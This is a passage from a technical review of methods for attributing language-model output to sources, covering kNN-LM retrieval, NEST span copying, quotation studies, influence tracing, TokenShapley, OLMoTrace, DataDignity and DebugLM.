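To find out why lower perplexity did not lead to better text, Wang and colleagues examined each word of the human-written continuations. Retrieval made the correct word more probable in only 42 percent of cases. In the other 58 percent, retrieval's share of the probability was below λ, so the neighbors as a group made the correct word less likely. Perplexity still fell because the improvements were much larger than the losses. Retrieval helped less than 40 percent of the time for adjectives, verbs and pronouns. Drozdov and colleagues had found that adjectives were among the words whose perplexity improved most, so that improvement probably came from a minority of adjectives.

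In generated text, the chosen words come from the model's own distribution, and this fixes retrieval's average share. If a program samples a word from the full mixture, the expected share is

Σ p(y) · [λ · p_kNN(y) ÷ p(y)] = λ · Σ p_kNN(y) = λ

The sum runs over all possible next words. With λ = 0.25, retrieval therefore supplies an average of 25 percent of the probability of the generated words, whether or not the neighbors are useful. Wang and colleagues' sampling method left out the least likely words, which changes the figure somewhat. An audit that attributed 25 percent of a text to the datastore would only have measured the setting of λ. The shares of individual words can still be informative because they vary around that average.

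The neighbors' predictions also become less certain as the generated text gets longer. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the retrieval distribution and of the base model's distribution. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more words. As generation continued, the retrieval distribution's entropy grew faster than the base model's, and the two distributions increasingly diverged. The researchers attribute this to exposure bias. The datastore's keys come from human writing, but the queries increasingly come from text the model generated, which may not resemble anything stored.

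Higher entropy means that a list of neighbors late in a generated text is less likely than an early one to point clearly to the chosen word, although a program could display both in the same way. It does not prove that the neighbors are wrong, because many different words may be reasonable at that point. Wang and colleagues also hypothesize that retrieval makes it harder for a model to recover from a mistake. If the model writes something odd, the search may return passages that resemble it and make more odd text likely.

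These experiments used small models, encyclopedia text and datastores of about 100 million tokens. Li and colleagues later tested a kNN-LM with much larger Llama-2-Chat models and a datastore of Wikipedia text. Retrieval raised average performance on four sets of questions from 35.0 to 37.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 44.1 to 44.9 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. These gains are small, and each word in a generated answer still has its own list of sources.

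### Copying phrases

A model can avoid some of these problems by copying several words at once from the same place. *Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Copy Generator, which writes by repeatedly choosing a phrase from a text collection. It compares a vector for the text so far with the vectors of stored phrases. The candidates also include ordinary vocabulary words, in case no phrase fits. In one example, the model continued a sentence about the film *Dune* with three phrases copied from documents and three items from its vocabulary: *Before*, *that* and a comma.

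The Copy Generator treats the same phrase in two documents as separate candidates, so every copied phrase has a definite source. Its phrase vectors encode the text on both sides of the phrase, whereas a kNN-LM's keys encode only the text before a word.

Human raters preferred the Copy Generator's continuations in 48 percent of comparisons with an ordinary model, and the ordinary model's in 28 percent. But when the Copy Generator sampled from the distribution, 43 percent of the phrases it copied were a single word and 83 percent were at most three words. Lan and colleagues recommend quoting the original source, especially for long phrases. However, the phrases averaged 2.2 words, so most are little better than single tokens for identifying where a sentence came from.

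### How NEST copies a span

Li and colleagues adapted the idea to existing language models with nearest neighbor speculative decoding, or NEST. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having it check several proposed words at once instead of producing them one at a time. A smaller model usually proposes the words, but NEST takes them from stored text.

NEST begins with an ordinary passage search. For most tasks, it searches about 33 million Wikipedia passages, each under 200 tokens long, by both shared words and similarity in meaning, and keeps the best 40. The language model then computes a key for each token in these passages, which creates a temporary datastore of at most about 8,000 entries. From then on, NEST works much like a kNN-LM and retrieves the 1,024 nearest entries for each word it chooses. A person could read all 40 passages in about an hour, but this second search ignores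 the rest of Wikipedia, even if the same sentence appears there.

NEST sets the retrieval weight λ from r, the nearest neighbor's squared distance divided by the farthest one's. The settings for Wikipedia give

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((r − 0.3) ÷ 0.1))

The weight is 0.73 when r is 0.2, 0.5 when r is 0.3, and 0.12 when r is 0.5.

NEST then picks the word with the highest probability in the mixture. If λ is below 0.5, it outputs only that word. Otherwise, it finds the neighbors that end in the word, selects the one with the largest weight, and proposes the 64-token span of that neighbor's passage that begins with the word.

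Finally, NEST checks the proposed words in order. It keeps a word if

p(copied word) > (γ ÷ 2) · p(most likely word)

where p is the mixture probability and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At the first word that fails, NEST discards the rest of the span and chooses a word from the mixture instead. If every word passes, it continues copying from the same passage. It also blocks the copied text from being used again in the same answer.

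The test is lenient. For the 70-billion-parameter model, γ is 0.05, so NEST keeps a copied word unless another word is at least 40 times as probable. For the 7-billion-parameter model, γ is 0.0005, and the threshold is 4,000 times. The passage also makes its own words more likely to pass, because the mixture includes the retrieval distribution and the copied word's own entry will often be among the neighbors. Passing the test therefore doesn't mean the model would have written the word by itself.

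### How much text NEST can trace

Li and colleagues measured attribution in answers to Natural Questions and in short biographies. They used two measures, the proportion of generated tokens that came from the corpus and the average length of consecutive spans from the same document. They also scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and estimates how many are true. These scores include a penalty for short texts. In the table, "in-context" means the model also had three retrieved passages in its input.

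| System | Answers: tokens from corpus | Answers: average span | Biographies: tokens from corpus | Biographies: average span | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST 7B | 93.4% | 18.4 | 95.5% | 27.9 | 38.9 |
| NEST 13B | 52.4% | 4.4 | 53.9% | 10.6 | 35.7 |
| NEST 70B | 58.8% | 4.3 | 58.6% | 7.0 | 41.6 |
| NEST 7B, in-context | 77.5% | 3.1 | 50.3% | 5.1 | 55.1 |
| NEST 13B, in-context | 33.2% | 3.0 | 48.5% | 5.9 | 58.4 |
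| NEST 70B, in-context | 44.9% | 3.9 | 80.7% | 11.0 | 59.2 |

A high proportion of copied text does not by itself indicate better attribution. The smallest model copied the most, probably largely because its test was the most lenient. The 70-billion-parameter model's answers had about 14 separate copied spans per 100 tokens, so a 20-word sentence would typically combine two or three of them with words from the model.

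Copying also did not make the biographies reliable. The smallest model had the most complete record of copied spans, with 95.5 percent of its tokens taken from Wikipedia. Copying raised its score from 27.2 without retrieval to 38.9, but the same model scored 56.5 when it had the retrieved passages in its input, a method that provides no record of copied spans. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NEST can make factual errors if either search finds the wrong text.

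Copying whole spans makes attribution more consistent without improving quality. In a test on the smallest model, adding span selection left FActScore unchanged at 41.6, while adding the acceptance test raised it to 46.8. NEST also improved speed, which had been one of the kNN-LM's main weaknesses. It made the largest model 1.8 times as fast, because that model could check many words together.

### What a copied span proves

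NEST can record where it copied a span from, which makes the span's origin certain. Quotations that a language model writes in the ordinary way don't have this guarantee. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code that were in their input. The models often replaced a word in the middle or continued past the end of the passage. The team's add-on, CopyGen, decides when to start copying, proposes a length, and checks each token. It raised the rate of exact copies by about 35 percent relative to the models alone.

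Other systems guarantee exact wording by having the model write a pointer, which a program replaces with the source text. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) suggests that Anthropic's citation feature works this way. The pointer can still be wrong. *GenProve* (2026), which trains models to write such pointers as they answer, describes correctly formatted pointers that lead to sentences on the right topic but without the needed evidence.

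Knowing where a span came from also doesn't tell readers whether the source supports the new sentence. Suppose a passage reads "The bridge opened in 1932 to trains but not to cars". NEST could copy "The bridge opened in 1932 to", reject *trains*, and continue with *cars*. Six of the seven words would come directly from a source that contradicts the sentence. NEST could also copy "was born in Leeds in 1951" from an article about one person into a biography of another. Readers would have to open the source to notice either mistake.

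Even exact quotations often provide too little evidence for the claims they accompany. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and support every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but a separate model judged that the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent and partially supported most of the others. The best models reached 72 to 78 percent full support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1 percent, so the sections usually contained the evidence, but the model had quoted the wrong part or too little.

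A system can answer entirely in quotations. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built one for research papers and call it "hallucination-free". Although it can't invent sentences, it can still quote unhelpful ones. Their best method for selecting text scored 53.6 out of 100 for agreement with the words human annotators marked as relevant. The test had only 20 questions, and the annotators found the task difficult.

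A copied span may also have made no difference to the answer, because the base model might have written the same words anyway.

### One source where several agreed

When several neighbors end in the chosen word, NEST copies from the one with the largest weight. Suppose it is continuing "Dahl was born in" with these invented neighbors, and retrieval has nearly all the weight:

| Next word | Weight | How the passage continues |
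|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.40 | "Oslo to a family of musicians" |
| Bergen | 0.21 | "Bergen in 1921" |
| Bergen | 0.20 | "Bergen in 1912" |
| Bergen | 0.19 | "Bergen, where her father taught" |

*Bergen* wins by 0.60 to 0.40, and NEST copies "Bergen in 1921". The citation would show only the copied passage, which supplied about a third of the retrieval probability for *Bergen*. It would omit the two other passages that ended in the same word and the closest passage, which had a different word. The copied year depends on a 0.01 difference in weight, and that weight was for *Bergen*, not for the year. Later words must pass the acceptance test, but either year might pass if the setting is lenient.

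A single citation is convenient for readers but would be a poor basis for dividing payments, because one publisher would get all the credit for a word that three had supplied. It would also hide how close the decision was. Without the cited passage, *Oslo* would lead *Bergen* by 0.51 to 0.49 among the remaining three, and NEST would probably write *Oslo* instead.

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) addresses how to cite sources when several news articles support the same statement in a summary. The system first extracts single claims from the articles, each with an exact quotation, and then groups claims from different articles that mean the same thing. The model writes the summary from these groups and must name the groups behind each sentence, so one sentence can cite several articles. For statements supported by at least two articles, this method found 64 percent of the supporting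 passages, up from 38 percent.

A search by meaning can group conflicting claims such as "30 killed" and "47 killed", so the system also checks that each claim implies the other. Guan stresses that every sentence can be traced to some source text, but that text may not support it. Assigning the sources before writing, instead of afterward, guaranteed this traceability but did not make the citations more accurate.

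Attribution is also ambiguous in systems that copy from large collections. *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (2024) lets a model use arbitrary phrases as if they were single words. In *Flow of Spans* (2026), which builds directly on the Copy Generator, Xue, Song and colleagues point out that a model can assemble the same sentence from different spans. It might copy "was born in Bergen" from one article, or "was born" from one and "in Bergen" from another. They train their model to explore many such combinations, which raised its MAUVE score to 31.7, compared with 26.1 for the Copy Generator. The training rewards fluent text that resembles human writing, with no preference for fewer sources. Two runs could therefore produce the same sentence with different lists of sources, and each list would correctly record how that run produced it.

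### How much text to cite

A short citation may not contain enough information, even though it seems easier to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models answer questions with citations to the chunks. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality was lowest with chunks of one or two sentences and usually highest with four or eight. The best chunk size improved citation scores by a median of 40 percent over the smallest chunks, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

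In one example, a model gave the right answer about a person's family but cited only the sentence that named Alberic III, not the following sentences that gave the relationship. Part of the improvement with larger chunks may come from the scoring, which counts a chunk as relevant if any part of it is. But the example shows that small units can leave out the evidence for an answer. This problem is worse for NEST, whose largest model copied an average of 4.3 tokens at a time in question answering. A useful display of NEST's sources would have to show the whole paragraph around each span and mark the copied words.

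## Tracing the output of models that do not retrieve

Most language models have no datastore, but a program can still search a text collection for passages that resemble a model's output. The results can look just like a kNN-LM's list of neighbors. But each neighbor in a kNN-LM has a term in the formula that produced the word, while a passage found this way has none because the search began after the model finished writing. A match is only a hypothesis that the model learned the words or the fact from that passage, or that the passage supports what the model wrote.

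A search that finds passages supporting a fact can still be poor at finding the passages that led a model to state it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a set of 365 million web passages, and searched all of C4 for passages behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. One search used BM25, the word-matching formula, which does not use the model. The other used their own method, TrackStar, which compares gradients. A text's gradient shows how training on it would adjust each of the model's parameters, and TrackStar looks for passages whose adjustments resemble those that would make the answer more likely.

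| Search | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a top-ten passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 found more evidence, but TrackStar found passages that changed the model more when it was trained further on them. In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a person may guess from associations between names and nationalities. If so, the passage may help explain the answer even though it doesn't support it. The extra training is an imperfect test of where an answer came from, because a passage may affect the finished model differently than it did during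 the original training. The two search methods agreed more as models grew larger and trained longer.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that answers a question about a document in its input. The document could affect the answer, and the user wants to know which of its words did. The method builds a small kNN-LM-style datastore from the document and searches it with a query computed from the question and the answer so far. The model has already chosen its next word, so the datastore is used only to assign credit for that word.

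The credit is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* by imagining that contributors join a group one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for whatever changes when it joins. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

Suppose the model wrote *Bergen*, and the datastore has two entries, A and B, both followed by *Bergen*. A group of entries scores one point if its nearest entry is followed by *Bergen*, and zero if the group is empty.

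| Order of joining | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A test that removed one entry at a time would give neither any credit. Shapley values can also be negative. Suppose A is closer to the query than B but ends in *Oslo*. If B is added first, it raises the score by 1, and adding A then lowers the score by 1 because A becomes the nearest entry. If A is added first, neither entry changes the score. On average, B gets 0.5 and A gets −0.5.

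Jia and colleagues favor the Shapley value because it is the only way of dividing credit that meets several fairness conditions. For example, the credits must add up to the total, equal contributors must get equal credit, and a contributor that never changes anything must get none.

A document of 300 tokens has 2³⁰⁰ possible groups, too many to test one by one, and most kinds of model would also need retraining for each group. Nearest-neighbor models need no retraining, and a new entry can change the result only if it is among the K nearest in its group, where K is the number of neighbors that vote. A program can therefore count the groups in which an entry matters without testing each one. When all K neighbors have equal votes, Jia and colleagues can calculate every exact value in roughly the time it takes to sort the entries by distance.

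Shapley values are harder to compute for weighted votes, because nearly every group of entries gives a slightly different probability. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) scores only whether the vote produces the right answer and rounds the weights to a limited set of values. The calculation time then grows with the square of the number of entries.

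TokenShapley uses their algorithm, but with K = 1 in all its experiments. With only one neighbor voting, the weights make no difference, and only the order of the distances matters. In the first *Bergen* example, A and B each get half the credit, however much their distances differ. In a kNN-LM with a temperature of 1, if B's distance were greater than A's by 5, A would have 99 percent of the retrieval weight. Shapley values and contribution shares can therefore differ widely for the same two entries.

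### The model or its stand-in

Xiao and colleagues first tested whether their TokenShapley scores identify the passages that people consider the source of an answer. On QuoteSum, a set of 1,319 answers in which annotators had marked the passage each key phrase came from, TokenShapley chose the right passage 91 to 93 percent of the time for three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. An earlier method that directly compares the model's internal states for answer and document scored 76 to 84 percent. The true gap may be smaller, because Xiao and colleagues ran their own version of the earlier method, and its developers had reported 89 to 90 percent for two of the three models.

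The annotators judged which passage contains the answer, so this test measures support. Only one experiment measured influence on the original model. Xiao and colleagues had two models summarize 1,000 news articles, removed the sentences with the highest scores from each article, and measured how far the log probability of the same summary fell. A larger fall means the removed sentences had more influence.

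| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| ContextCite, 8 reruns | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 64 reruns | 1.38 | 1.48 |

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences, checks how each removal affects the model's response, and fits a simple formula to the results. TokenShapley doesn't rerun the model with sentences removed, yet it found more influential sentences than ContextCite did with eight reruns. With 64 reruns, ContextCite was better. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite directly optimizes this measure of influence, but the measure is close to what users want to know when they ask which sentences the model relied on.

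TokenShapley's scores therefore give some information about the original model, but they exactly describe only a nearest-neighbor stand-in. Wang, Mittal and Jia call the nearest-neighbor model in such methods a "proxy model". The calculation doesn't check whether the original model chose its word the same way. If that model produced the answer from its training, without using the document, the document's tokens could still get high scores. Only tokens identical to the one the model wrote can get positive credit, so a sentence that the model paraphrased may get none.

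Without rerunning the model, one can check whether the stand-in would have chosen the same word. Because the credits add up to the total, they sum to zero wherever the stand-in would have chosen a different one. A display could flag those words, since explaining the stand-in's choice does not explain the model's when the two differ.

A sentence that doesn't support the answer can rank highly even when the answer is right. In one example, the model correctly answered that Tom Brady had the most wins of any National Football League quarterback. The sentence that gives his record scored 16.8. A sentence about Peyton Manning setting "the then-record for wins" came second with 2.83, although it doesn't support the answer. Xiao and colleagues suspect that it ranked second because "record for wins" is worded similarly to "most wins".

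### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a model's entire training text for exact matches to its output. This is possible only for models whose training text is available, such as Ai2's OLMo models. The training text of the largest OLMo model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To trace a response, the program looks up the text that starts at each token of the response. Each lookup finds where that text would fall in the sorted list, and one of the two neighboring entries must share the longest run of opening tokens with it. Each starting point therefore needs only one lookup, and the lookups can run in parallel.

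Most of the matches are short, ordinary phrases. The program discards matches that lie inside longer ones and then keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the response, preferring long sequences of rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response as the query. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds for responses of about 458 tokens.

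To check the ranking, Liu, Blanton and colleagues had GPT-4o rate documents for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The top-ranked document averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63 percent of the top-ranked documents scored at least 2, meaning they were on the right topic. A human expert's ratings of an earlier version agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's. These ratings concern only the topic, so a document can score 3 without having influenced or supported the response.

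Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that a matching document caused the model's response, and not to treat it as evidence or a citation for what the model wrote. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe such documents as "likely to be influential" and present a case in which OLMo solved a competition math problem. One line of its solution, which calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the training text. The model may have learned the calculation from that text, but it would write the same line if it had learned it from other examples.

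An exact match proves that the model had the opportunity to learn the words from that document. Whether it needed the document depends on what would happen without it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining. The researchers trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model would write exactly when given the first. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 such passages. The researchers then removed these passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch.

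When the researchers removed only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new models still completed up to 40 percent of the passages. When they removed all text that shared any five-token sequence with a passage, the models completed about 1 percent. The researchers found near-duplicates in the original training text for every remaining passage they looked up. Others were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Exact copies therefore mattered for most of the passages, but the models completed many others without them, and displaying the exact copies of those passages would have pointed to text that the model did not need.

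An exact search can also miss the source. In a second experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on altered copies of a recent text, for example with random letters switched between upper and lower case. The models could reproduce the original exactly or almost exactly, although their training text contained no long sequence from it.

### Invented articles with known sources

Testing a tracing method requires knowing which document a response came from, which is rarely possible with real facts because so many documents repeat them. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, therefore trained nine existing models further on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and used various methods to rank the documents by how likely they were to be the source of each response.

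The test includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omit or change the facts needed for the answer. The questions are also disguised in four ways, for example by adding irrelevant text or asking indirectly. The figures below show how often a correct source was among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models.

| Questions | Best of eleven existing search methods | Trained ranker |
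|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five kinds | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The ranker, trained on examples with known sources and on anti-documents, was clearly better than ordinary search. For indirect questions, however, its top ten results usually contained no correct source.

The ranker can use the text of the question and response, the model's internal states, or both. For ordinary questions, text alone worked best. A ranker that uses only text would return the same list for any other model that gave the same response to the same question, so the list can't show how this particular model produced the response. Internal states helped most when unrelated words replaced many of those in the question.

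The benchmark also defines the correct source as the document that supports the output. The nine models apparently trained on the anti-documents too, and an anti-document may well have helped teach a model the subject's name, but the benchmark counts it as a wrong answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation", and they recommend using the ranking to help human auditors.

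### A model that names its training data

Models can also be trained to report where their answers come from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) trains models to cite individual documents from their training text, in experiments with synthetic data. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to identify the source dataset. Each training example appears in two forms, one ordinary and one with a debugging marker before the question and a tag for the dataset after the answer. A developer can later add the marker to any question to get an answer with a tag.

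Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, including medical advice, questions about invented authors, and multiple-choice questions about dangerous technologies. On test questions that the models had not seen in training, the tags were right about 96 percent of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter model, which read only the answers and had no access to the answering model's internal states, named the right dataset about 98 percent of the time. A model can therefore score high just by recognizing the kind of answer each dataset contains.

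Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM does more than this. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. DebugLM's tags remained accurate, while methods that compare answers with the training text failed almost completely on one dataset. But those methods used only the letter, whereas DebugLM's input also included the question, so it could have identified the dataset from the question's subject. A stronger test would use a question that two datasets answer differently and check whether the tag changes with the answer.

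DebugLM can also suppress a dataset. When the developer puts the dataset's tag before each question, the model refuses nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost no others. Mo and colleagues trained the model to refuse in this way, but what it learned from the dataset remains in its parameters. The training lowered one model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.6 to 52.1 percent, and the other model's score by only 1.4 points. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags, which would make invented information look well sourced.

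### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it matches | Did the match affect the output by construction? | What deletion would change | What it leaves unexplained | Scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM neighbors | The vector of the current context with those of stored contexts | Yes | Later predictions lose the neighbor's term | The base model's share, and why the vectors are close | About 3 billion entries |
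| TokenShapley | The vector of the question and partial answer with those of contexts in a document | No, though the model had read the document | The stand-in's scores at once, and perhaps the answer if the model runs again | Whether the model worked like the stand-in | One document or set of passages per question |
| OLMoTrace | Exact sequences of tokens | No, though the document was in the training text | The display, but not the model without retraining | Paraphrased sources, and whether the model needed the match | 4.6 trillion tokens |
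| DataDignity's ranker | Learned vectors of responses and documents | No, though the models had trained on the articles | The ranking, but not the model without retraining | Whether the document caused the response | 3,537 articles and their variants |
| DebugLM | A question and answer with a dataset's tag | No, since the tag follows the answer | Nothing without retraining, though a tag can trigger a refusal | Which documents mattered, and how | Five datasets, or up to 199 tags within one |

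How easily someone can test a match also depends on its entry in the deletion column. A kNN-LM neighbor or a document in the input is quick to test. To test training text, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to train a new model for each filter, and each filter removed thousands of passages at once. OLMo's training text is more than 100 times as large as theirs, so retraining to test a single OLMoTrace match is hardly practical. TrackStar can estimate a passage's influence without retraining, but its index for C4 alone takes up 87 terabytes, and C4 has less than 4 percent as many tokens as OLMo's training text.
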